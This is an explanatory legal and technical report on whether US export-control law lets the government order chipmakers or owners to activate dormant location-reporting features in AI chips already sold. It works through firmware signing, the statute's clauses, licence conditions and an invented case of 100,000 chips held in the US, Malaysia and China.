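# Legal authority for a government to order activation of features built into sold AI chips

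## What an activation order would have to make someone do

AI chips are processors designed for training and running artificial-intelligence models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), sold in successive generations named Ampere, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions, but smugglers have found ways round them. US prosecutors have brought cases against rings accused of trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Once a chip has left the country, export officials have no reliable way to locate it. *Location Verification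 for AI Chips*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was an early and detailed proposal to have the chips report their own location.

Chips that customers own already contain much of what such reporting needs. A dormant feature is an unused function that is already in a sold chip or that an update could add. An activation order is a binding government demand that the maker or the owner switch on a dormant feature. Whether any US law permits such an order depends on exactly what it would make people do, which is first an engineering question.

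### The signing key

Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip itself, beneath the operating system and whatever model the customer is training. The maker signs every version by running the code and a secret key through a calculation that produces a short string of digits. The chip can check this string but cannot produce it, and the check fails if anyone changes even one character of the code.

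Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how the H100 loads and verifies its firmware by intercepting traffic between the chip and Nvidia's driver, the program on the host computer that operates the GPU. When the GPU starts up, the driver sends the firmware and its signature to a small security processor on the chip, which checks the signature before letting the code run. That code then checks the next, larger piece of firmware before starting it. The firmware usually arrives inside Nvidia's ordinary driver releases. The manufacturer also burns a unique identity key into each chip. The chip derives another key from it to sign "attestation reports", which list cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings it is running. Anyone checking a report compares it with reference values from one Nvidia service and uses another to confirm that the chip's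 certificates are still valid.

The buyer owns the chip outright, but the maker still controls which firmware it will run. Even if BIS wrote a working update itself, no H100 would run it without Nvidia's signature, unless someone stole the signing key or broke the signature check. A government that wants to change chips already sold therefore has to go through the maker.

However, the maker can more easily block a firmware change than impose one, because the driver sits on the owner's computer and the owner chooses when to replace it. An owner who stays on last year's driver will generally stay on last year's firmware. The H100 appears to have some protection against rolling firmware back to an older version, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judged it probably not secure enough. Even perfect roll-back protection would not make an owner install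 an update.

### From the order to a working feature

Of the dormant features, location reporting by timed pings has had the most work done on it. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its own key and replies, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark, or within about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is a third slower. Using several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be.

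Someone would have to write the firmware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an update that gives each chip a secret key, stores the key securely and opens a narrow channel for the chip to respond to landmarks. It estimates that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is little compared with a large chipmaker's profits. Estimates of the time needed vary more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, Avellar and Grunewald allow about a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years, perhaps because it deals with treaties between states, where a government may be the one cheating.

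The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who works on chip security, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports both statements, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's. A rudimentary version already works on H100s, which is better evidence than either statement. Transformer notes that the demonstration ran on rented Google servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that few obstacles remain because the communication hardware is already on the chips.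 Still, finishing the firmware is skilled work on a product that does not yet exist, and a company ordered to do it would have to do much more than one ordered to hand over its records.

Then the maker has to sign the update, which takes almost no labour but which nobody else can do. A government could commission the code from a contractor and ask the maker only for the signature, but the signature is also how owners know that the maker vouches for the update.

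The maker would then have to send out the update, which in practice means publishing a driver release. It could offer location reporting as a separate download or include it in the same release as the next security fixes, in which case owners would have to take both or neither.

Whoever operates the machines has to install the firmware. The chip loads its firmware as it starts, so the operator has to interrupt whatever the chip is doing and restart it. The operator also has to keep the chip able to reach the landmarks. A chip in a crate or a warehouse doesn't respond to them, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that the method would miss any diversion between export and first use.

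Last, someone has to pass the results to the government. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS periodically ask exporters or end users to start a check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, would leave the whole process to the companies, which would tell the government only after confirming a diversion. The first arrangement needs the legal power to impose a standing duty to answer official requests, while the second needs the power to make companies report violations they discover.

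The maker would have to write, sign and send the update, the owner would have to install it, and either could hand over the results. An order addressed only to the maker would therefore produce a signed update that no customer has to install, while owners could not comply with an order addressed only to them because there would be no update to install.

### Reporting features and restricting features

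A reporting feature sends information, such as the chip's location, without affecting its performance. A restricting feature slows, blocks or disables the chip under set conditions, with a kill switch as the extreme case. Compulsory reporting resembles the record-keeping that regulators already require of exporters. Compulsory restriction takes away the use of a chip the owner has paid for, and a statute that lets an agency collect information does not obviously let it switch chips off.

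In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls and rejects any hardwired control that could disable a GPU without the user's consent. Its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, fitted that description during development. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reported that the software was opt-in and could not disable GPUs remotely. Nvidia has since said that it will require the tool for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. An activation order would also remove the user's choice. Compulsory location reporting would fail Nvidia's test of consent even if it didn't slow or disable any chips, so a company could object to a reporting order on principle.

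A feature that only reports information can also later be made to restrict use. "Region locking" starts from a location check and adds a consequence: a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. Foster plans a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with the licence verified before a chip could connect. A chip that failed this check would be useless to its owner. Some restrictions involve no reporting, such as a cap on how fast chips may exchange data, which is meant to stop people from joining them into large clusters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls this cap "a usage restriction rather than a way to better track chips".

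A smuggler will leave a reporting feature off. A restricting feature would not help much with chips already sold, because the smuggler would have to install that too. Missing reports might still help BIS if it had a register of which chips should be reporting, because the ones that never did would be worth investigating. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry of this kind to guard against faked locations.

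### What an update can add to a sold chip

An activation order can require only what the chip's hardware already supports. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), that may be a fair amount, since changes to firmware or drivers can build on security features that chips already have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the published proposals into 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. The table lists the mechanisms relevant to an activation order, plus the attestation that Nvidia's chips already perform.

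| Function | Kind | Prospects on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting which firmware and settings a chip runs | Reporting | Already present on the H100 and on Blackwell's B200 |
| Location by timed pings | Reporting | Firmware update; prototype on the H100 |
| Counting computations with existing performance counters | Reporting | Possible in principle; the counters resist tampering poorly |
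| Expiring licence that cuts a chip to 1% of its speed | Restricting | Needs research; could build on existing security features |
| Region locking | Restricting | Needs research |
| Cap on data exchange between chips | Restricting | Speculative; no chip has such a cap built in |
| Off-switch circuits spread across the chip | Restricting | New silicon only |
| Separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure | Either | New hardware only |

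The functions closest to being usable mostly report information, while those that restrict a chip mostly need further research or new silicon. The most detailed off-switch design puts thousands of small security blocks on the chip, each made of about 40,000 transistors and able to halt a piece of essential logic when its licence runs out. A software update cannot add these blocks to an existing chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a guarantee processor to enforce rules on how a chip behaves, which would also have to be physically added. For on-chip metering of computation, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in service. Congress could require such hardware in future products, but that would be a manufacturing standard and would not change the chips already in data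 centres.

Ansari's ratings probably understate what a maker could do to a cooperative customer's chips. He took the more cautious view where his sources disagreed, and much of the missing research concerns resistance to determined tampering. Slowing down a chip is easier when its owner isn't resisting. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that uses licences to unlock processor features. A chipmaker might have trouble maintaining in court that it has no means of restricting a chip it has sold.

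The chip's age also matters. Nvidia's location software was to come first to Blackwell chips, and The Standard reported that the company was still examining options for Hopper and Ampere. Attestation has moved faster. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, while Intel's 2026 documentation lists support for attesting several H100s or B200s together. The most serious problem is the security of the keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key and use other equipment to answer the landmark in its place. They propose identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that makers typically cannot repair hardware vulnerabilities after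 manufacture, though they can fix some in firmware, so a later order may not be able to fix a flaw in the silicon.

### Rule, order and licence condition

A US agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. BIS therefore needs a statute that authorises it to demand a firmware update, however useful or cheap the update would be and however serious the smuggling problem is. Under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, an agency may issue a substantive rule or order, or impose a sanction, only within the authority that Congress has delegated to it. The definitions in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* include as a sanction any requirement or limitation "affecting the freedom of a person", and they count companies as persons, so almost any activation order from an agency would qualify.

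A current dispute over cloud computing depends on the same point. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access to GPU servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would apply them worldwide and backed efforts in Congress to authorise them by statute, which suggests that their current legal basis is open to dispute.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, explains in *Administrative Procedure Act* that agencies decide things by making rules or by adjudicating. A rule sets policy for the future, usually for everyone who fits its terms. For example, a rule could require every maker of chips above a certain performance to release location firmware by July. Adjudication ends in an order, which resolves a particular matter. For example, BIS might find that one company broke the export rules and order it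 to correct the violation. "Activation order", as used above, is broader than this technical sense of "order". It could be a rule or an adjudicative order, or it could come from the President or a court.

Under the Act, licensing includes "conditioning" a licence and ends in an order, so a licence condition is legally part of an order. In practice it works more like a term of a bargain, because the agency permits the export on certain terms and the company can decline them by giving up the export. That makes conditions easier to defend than bare commands. It also limits them to people who need a licence, and a firm in Ohio that bought its chips from a US maker and keeps them in Ohio has no export to license.

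### A test case

The following case is invented. A US company has sold 100,000 AI chips with dormant location reporting. The chips have the keys and network connections they need, and the maker has yet to finish and sign the firmware that would make them answer landmarks. Of the 100,000:

- 60,000 are in US data centres that belong to US firms.
- 30,000 went, under valid export licences, to a cloud company in Malaysia.
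- 10,000 are in China, where smugglers took them without a licence.

The maker is in the United States and could write, sign and publish one update for all the chips, but the groups holding them differ in how easily they could be made to install it. An American court could easily enforce an order against the US firms. The Malaysian company has done nothing wrong and is outside US territory, although it has reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Malaysia is among the countries covered by the new remote access rules. Whoever holds the chips in China is unknown and would be foolish to install the update. The government could therefore most easily compel reporting from the 60,000 chips held by the US firms, but this would help export enforcement least, because it is least worried about where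 those chips are.

Four questions apply to each legal power. Is it triggered by a licence application, a declared emergency, a suspected crime or a product defect? Does it bind the maker, the owner or both? Which of the three groups of chips does it cover? Can it require someone to write, sign, send or install the code, or to hand over the results?

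## How far export control law follows a chip after it is sold

Export control law is the natural place to look for the power to order activation, since location reporting is mainly meant to help BIS enforce export controls. The governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), covers civilian goods and "dual-use" goods that also have military uses. ECRA clearly lets the government restrict where a chip goes after its first sale, but it is much less clear whether BIS could use it to make someone change the chip.

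### Which movements need permission

ECRA, which begins at section 4801 of title 50 in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, defines an export to include "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States". A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is "a change in the end-use or end user" within a single foreign country. If a cloud company in Malaysia ships its chips to Thailand, it reexports them. If it sells them to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, it makes an in-country transfer, even if the chips do not move. Software is also an item, so sending firmware abroad is an export, although BIS does not control most software that a maker publishes for anyone to download.

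The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* directs the President to control all three kinds of movement, by both Americans and foreigners, for items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". BIS explains what that phrase covers in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it issues under ECRA. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists everything inside the United States and all US-origin items "wherever located" as "subject to the EAR". An item keeps that status when it is sold or resold.

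US export controls usually still apply to a chip made abroad. Most of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan and might not count as US-origin items, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers such chips with a foreign-direct-product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made AI chip is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is the product of listed US technology. The rule applies to chips destined for anywhere in the world, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia is in much the same legal position as one shipped from California.

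Being subject to the EAR does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. BIS warns against confusing "subject to the EAR" with a licence requirement, and under its *General Prohibitions* people may carry out transactions without a licence unless a rule requires one. The Malaysian company can run its chips for years without asking the US government for permission, though it may need permission to send them elsewhere or transfer them to someone else.

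One BIS rule could make a chip's continued use depend on repeated government permission. If customers need a software key to use a piece of hardware, or to renew their licence to use it, BIS controls the key at the same level as the hardware. An existing export authorisation for the hardware also covers the key. But if the government later puts the customer on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties whom exporters may supply only with a licence, each new key would need a licence too. A chip that stopped working without a monthly key would therefore be subject to BIS's control every month. AI chips do not generally work this way today, and BIS has excluded "keys that unlock dormant functionality in an item" from the rule. A key that only switched on location reporting would therefore not need a licence under this rule.

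### The powers in section 4813

Section 4813 of the U.S. Code lists sixteen things the Secretary of Commerce is to do in carrying out ECRA. None mentions firmware, location or remote control, so an activation order would have to rely on more general wording.

| Clause | Key words | What an order might draw from it |
|---|---|---|
| (5) | "imposing conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons" in connection with licences | Location reporting as a term of a licence |
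| (7) | "require measures for compliance with the export controls established under this subchapter" | A standing duty to switch reporting on |
| (8) | "require and obtain such information" as is necessary to carry out ECRA | Handing over location data |
| (9) | "require, to the extent feasible, identification of items subject to controls" | Making each chip prove which chip it is |
| (10) | "inspect, search, detain, or seize" controlled items | Disabling a diverted chip, at a stretch |
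| (16) | "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", if no other law prohibits it | Whatever the other clauses leave out |

Clause (5) gives the clearest authority, but only when somebody needs a licence. BIS can require a single company to get one by sending it an "is informed" letter, a power that clause (15) confirms. For chips already delivered, most of the argument is about clause (7).

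### Whether "measures for compliance" covers location reporting

Government lawyers would begin by arguing that "measures" is a broad term in ordinary use, and that it covers switching on a location check. Clause (7) doesn't mention licences, and Congress had already dealt with licence conditions in clause (5), so they would say clause (7) must add something. The "export controls" include controls on reexport and in-country transfer, which last as long as the chip does. An owner in Malaysia already has a duty not to send restricted chips to China without a licence, even if it never plans to move them, and a location report is evidence that it is complying.

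Other parts of the statute support this argument. Section 4812 requires the President to enforce the controls "through means such as regulations, requirements for compliance" and various lists, and the words "such as" leave room for other means. Section 4819 makes it unlawful to "refrain from engaging in any conduct required by" an order, so Congress expected some orders to require action. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section also authorises "post-shipment verifications", which are checks that officials make on goods after export. A timed ping from a landmark server does part of this checking remotely.

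A chipmaker's lawyers would reply that all these powers depend on a transaction. Section 4813 begins "In carrying out this subchapter", and the subchapter mainly requires the President to control the movement of items. Congress also covered some activities of US persons that need not involve moving a controlled item, but only those it listed: work relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Running an ordinary commercial data centre is not on the list. On this argument, a company that keeps its chips where the licence allowed is already complying, and a maker that exported them lawfully has done what the law required. BIS would have no transaction to attach an order to unless the chips were moved again.

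The lawyers could also point to section 4820, where Congress says the Secretary should publish guidelines to help companies adopt export control programmes "on a voluntary basis". That wording would be odd if BIS could already impose any compliance measure it liked. Section 4811 also commits the government to using export controls "only to the extent necessary" to restrict exports on national security or foreign policy grounds. They would surely mention the Chip Security Act as well, since Congress would have less reason to consider a bill requiring location checks if BIS could already order them.

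Some export control duties continue after delivery, contrary to the strict form of the transaction argument. Post-shipment verification is one example, and BIS can also require exporters to keep records of completed sales. But these continuing duties mostly fall on people connected with an export, and they require those people to keep, disclose or open to inspection something that already exists. Section 4813 does not expressly authorize BIS to make a company develop a new function for a product it has already sold.

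Clause (7) therefore fits some activation orders better than others. Its wording can reasonably cover an order to leave working location software switched on in chips that went abroad under licence. Covering an order to write and sign new firmware would stretch the wording much further. If the chips have never left the United States, it is hard to identify which export control the owner would be complying with.

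Clause (8) is safer for the government to rely on because it covers information directly and names foreign persons as well as US ones. If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software produces location records, BIS could demand them without ordering anyone to activate a feature. Commerce can also subpoena records, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. But the enforcement provision covers testimony and "books, records, and other writings", which poorly describes firmware that hasn't been written. Customers worried about leaks would have some protection because officials must withhold such information from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest.

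Clause (9) may fit this technology, since a chip that signs a challenge with its own key is literally identifying itself. But "identification" might mean no more than a serial number on an invoice. The words "to the extent feasible" suggest that Congress expected practical limits on what could be identified. BIS could learn from a signed reply which chip sent it, but not where the chip is, so an order for timed location checks would also need clause (7).

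Features that restrict a chip are much harder to justify under any of these clauses. ECRA generally leaves the use of a lawfully held chip uncontrolled, so it gives BIS little ground for slowing one. For diverted chips, the government might compare a remote shutdown to the seizure that clause (10) allows. But ECRA subjects seized property to the forfeiture procedures in title 18, and the power to seize goods does not obviously let officials make a company disable goods that belong to someone else.

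### General Prohibition Ten

Export law places further restrictions on a chip once someone has moved it illegally. Under BIS's tenth general prohibition, nobody may sell, store, use, finance or "otherwise service, in whole or in part, any item subject to the EAR" if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Section 4819 of the U.S. Code contains nearly the same ban, so the prohibition doesn't depend on BIS's rules alone.

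This ban applies even to chips that are not being moved, which weakens the claim that ECRA is only about movement. But it also lets chipmakers reasonably reply that Congress knew how to regulate an item's storage and use after export, and did so here only where there was a violation.

BIS interprets the ban broadly. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies in the United States and abroad that merely using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, could bring criminal and administrative penalties, because BIS saw a "high probability" that the chips had been designed or produced in violation of US controls. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse what it can do. The law firm Freshfields concluded in *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the guidance effectively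 required a licence for any other use of the chips. If BIS applies the ban to Huawei chips that were probably made in violation of US controls, the case for applying it to a data centre in China that knowingly runs smuggled Nvidia chips is stronger.

The export rules forbid a maker from servicing a chip known to be in smugglers' hands, and supplying a firmware update to a particular customer's chip is a service in any ordinary sense. Nvidia's public position is consistent with this ban. A spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* that diverted products "would have no service, support, or updates". An order to activate location reporting on such a chip would therefore require Nvidia to break the export rules.

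BIS could easily remove this obstacle by issuing a licence for the update, since the statutory ban applies "unless valid authorization is obtained". The maker could not rely on a licence exception, a standing permission that exporters use without applying, because BIS allows none for this prohibition. A sensible activation order would include written authorisation for the update.

The maker's knowledge is harder to establish, because smugglers can download the same driver releases as lawful customers. Knowing that some chips have been diverted may not count as knowing that a particular chip has. But BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper destination or user, so a maker cannot safely ignore them.

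Once location reporting works, though, the maker may receive a reply showing that a chip is in Shenzhen. The maker then has knowledge, and continuing to support that chip could be a crime. This gives makers a reason not to want the information. It also creates a problem for investigators, who may prefer to leave the chip running to see who is using it. Unless BIS says otherwise in writing, the maker's safest course is to stop supporting the chip at once, which could alert the people holding it.

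### Penalties for refusing an order

Disobeying a valid order under ECRA is itself a violation. Under the U.S. Code, a willful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A civil penalty requires no proof of willfulness and can reach $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever is greater. Congress originally set the fixed amount at $300,000, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the current one. The 2025 amount still applies because Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies not to change their penalties after a government shutdown left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the price data it needed. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* confirms that this applies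 to export control penalties.

A refusal to activate a feature may not involve a transaction whose value BIS could double. The fixed sum would then apply, and the maximum penalty would depend on how BIS counted violations. If BIS counted the refusal as one violation, the penalty would be negligible for a large chipmaker. If it treated each of 30,000 chips as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $11.2 billion. ECRA has no rule for counting violations in this situation.

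BIS can also revoke a violator's licences and bar it from exporting controlled items. For a company that sells AI chips worldwide, an export ban would probably be a more serious threat than the fine.

### Little procedure and limited review

An agency imposing a new technical duty on an industry usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its decision. Companies can then ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary. BIS can avoid nearly all of this because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts functions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's main requirements for rule-making, adjudication and judicial review.

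The exemption covers section 558. BIS still has only its delegated powers, but a company cannot sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce that limit.

Before amending the EAR, the President must still notify two congressional committees and explain why. BIS must also offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. Neither requirement gives chipmakers a right to comment on a draft location rule, and ECRA does not require the President to declare an emergency. An administration that wanted to act quickly could therefore issue a binding rule without first taking comments, and companies would have to comply or risk penalties.

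A company could still sue on the ground that BIS had acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*). The usual authority is *Leedom v. Kyne*, a 1958 Supreme Court decision that *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021) describes as a narrow exception. The challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear statutory limit. Showing that the agency chose the weaker of two readings is generally not enough. A clear violation is difficult to prove when the limit depends on a phrase as loose as "measures for compliance".

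The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) tested this kind of claim. Commerce had put a textile company from Xinjiang on the Entity List after concluding that it used forced labour. The company had a respectable textual argument, because section 4813 provides for a list of foreign threats under a particular set of national security purposes, while human rights protection appears elsewhere in ECRA's policy statement. The district court refused a preliminary injunction, and the appeals court affirmed (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022). Government lawyers defending an activation order would cite the case in support of clause (16), because the digest by Midpage, a case-law service, lists that "residual grant" of power among the relevant provisions.

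The precedent is limited because it concerned a preliminary injunction and a foreign firm losing access to American goods. A judge might scrutinize more closely an order requiring an American company to write software and install it on its customers' property.

Constitutional claims also remain available, because section 4821 removes review under the Administrative Procedure Act but does not mention the Constitution. A company could instead disobey the order and challenge its validity at a penalty hearing or criminal trial, though few boards would choose to do so.

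The lack of review also affects what BIS has to explain. Moloney (2025) criticises Entity List decisions for poor transparency and long delays, and proposes that officials give listed companies factual reasons and cite the ECRA provisions they rely on. The same reform would matter for activation orders, because a maker can hardly argue that BIS has misread clause (7) without knowing whether BIS is relying on it.

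### The three groups of chips

In the hypothetical case, 60,000 of the 100,000 chips are in American data centres. They are subject to the EAR, but their owners have not exported them. Selling them from Ohio to Texas is not an in-country transfer either, since that term covers only transfers within a foreign country, so the sale ordinarily needs no permission. Letting a foreign engineer use the chips is not an export, because the rule on "deemed exports" inside the United States covers technology and source code, not chips. BIS could argue that smugglers buy chips in America and that reporting would catch them as they take the chips abroad, but the same argument would let it regulate the design of anything that might later be exported. For chips still in the United States, ECRA gives BIS a fair claim to sales records but only a weak basis for ordering activation.

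The 10,000 diverted chips in China, by contrast, already involve an export violation, and anyone who knowingly uses or services them commits another. BIS could authorise the maker to send the chips a firmware update, and could threaten the holders with penalties if it found them. But ECRA gives BIS no practical way to make unknown people in China install the update. The maker could help most by handing over records, such as serial numbers and the names of the first buyers.

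The 30,000 chips in Malaysia are the strongest case for an activation order under ECRA. They went abroad under licence, they remain subject to the EAR, and the government has a clear interest in whether they stay there. BIS could demand existing location data from both the maker and the cloud company under clause (8), and could reasonably argue under clause (7) that both must keep a working reporting feature switched on. But the firmware for these chips is unfinished, so BIS would first have to persuade a court that "measures for compliance" can include writing and signing it. Even then, the Malaysian company would have to install the update. BIS undertakes to act abroad consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible, so its main leverage over the company is its control of the next shipment.

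## Licence conditions, software updates and sales contracts as leverage

BIS can press a company to activate a feature without the power to order it, if BIS controls something the company still wants. A chipmaker wants permission to export its next batch of chips, and its customers want those chips, along with updates and technical support for the ones they already have. BIS can make export permission depend on location reporting, and the chipmaker can put the same condition on updates and support. Because a company can always refuse, this pressure largely avoids the argument over what "measures for compliance" means, but it is weak against anyone who can easily do without what is being withheld.

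### How BIS puts a condition in a licence

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application for an export licence. *Part 750* of the EAR, BIS's export rules, gives each department 30 days to recommend denial or approval, and approval can come with conditions. A Defense Department official could therefore propose, as a condition of the licence for a particular sale, that the AI chips report their location.

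BIS must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. If the applicant agrees to a delay, the 90 days stop running while the two sides discuss a proposed condition, and few applicants will refuse a delay when the alternative may be a denial. If BIS intends to deny the application, it must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would make it reconsider. It could then write that it would approve the sale if the chips reported their location. The maker could decline, but with a large order waiting it would probably finish the location-reporting firmware.

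A licence can also impose separate duties on the maker and the customer. BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* makes the exporter responsible for every condition except those directed at someone else. The exporter must pass those conditions on in writing and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. One licence could therefore require the maker to sign and publish the firmware, and the Malaysian cloud company to install it and keep the chips online. The rule gives "a reporting requirement that must be made by the ultimate consignee" (the final recipient) as an example of a condition.

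### Changing a licence after the chips have shipped

All export licences are "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". Read alone, those words would let BIS add location reporting to a licence years after delivery. But the rest of the regulatory paragraph deals mostly with shipments that BIS may need to stop or recall in transit, and it does not mention goods that a customer has already installed.

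A separate provision on when licence conditions end is more helpful. It releases exporters who have shipped under a condition, and "foreign consignees who have agreed to such conditions", once the goods no longer need a licence. This release would be unnecessary if conditions ended at shipment, so they must normally continue afterwards. However, the provision refers to foreign buyers who have agreed to the conditions. A Malaysian company that accepted record-keeping duties when it bought its chips has not agreed to install new firmware two years later.

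BIS could avoid this problem by writing licences that require the buyer to install location firmware within, say, 60 days of its release, even if the firmware doesn't exist when the chips are shipped. Licences usually last four years, so if one lacks such a term, BIS can still use undelivered chips as leverage. Suppose the Malaysian company had permission to receive 50,000 chips and 30,000 have arrived. BIS could suspend delivery of the other 20,000 until the first 30,000 report their location. It would then get the feature activated on delivered chips without having to show that it can change the terms on which they were sold.

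The government has more leverage over dishonest buyers. If an application contained a false statement about a material fact, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. That makes the original export unlicensed, and anyone who knowingly services the chips risks breaking General Prohibition Ten. Such a buyer might well accept location reporting as part of a settlement.

Relaxing export controls could remove licence conditions from chips already exported. If BIS decided in 2028 that H100s could go to Malaysia without a licence, any reporting condition on H100s already there would lapse. AI chips age quickly, so BIS could relax controls on them while many were still in use.

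### What BIS has required so far

BIS has already attached demanding conditions to AI chips. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, after previously presuming that it would refuse them. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), an applicant must, among other things:

- have an independent US laboratory test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country;
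- show that the total processing power of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of that sold to customers in the United States;
- describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers;
- list the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
- verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will not give model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

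Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so the last condition governs what people do with a chip's output long after delivery, which is arguably more intrusive than asking where the chip is. But BIS did not require the chips themselves to report anything. The laboratory checks their performance, and BIS may confirm the applicant's other statements by "any methods it deems appropriate". BIS evidently believes its licensing power covers conduct after the sale, but the rule does not show that it has used that power to demand a feature.

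The same is true of its programme for data centres. In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) authorisation. A data centre meets strict security requirements in advance, and exporters can then ship to it without a separate licence for each sale, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. This would suit location reporting well, because a centre that stopped reporting could lose its approved status. But the requirements BIS has publicised concern the security of buildings, networks and staff. For the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan to license AI chips worldwide, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed ownership, personnel and supply-chain security, along with a federal cloud-security standard. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and removed most of it in November 2026.

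The November 2026 rule that replaced it gives BIS more influence over chips already in use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is based in the United States. They also need a licence for any destination if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 570 of the most powerful chips covered by the January rule. The requirement also applies if an owner starts serving such customers later, even if they bought the chips second-hand.

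Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". An operator in Malaysia may therefore need BIS's permission to continue a business that runs on chips it already owns, and BIS could require the chips to report their location in return. The threat concerns future exports, so an operator that plans to buy no more American chips has less reason to apply. Some operators may also dispute that they need permission. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments "significant but contestable".

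### Updates as exports

BIS could also control exports of the firmware itself. It has long treated software as exported when a company makes it available for download abroad, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But it generally did not treat it as an export when foreigners used software on an American server without downloading it or receiving a licence key. On that view, a landmark server in Virginia could probably query a chip in Malaysia without exporting anything.

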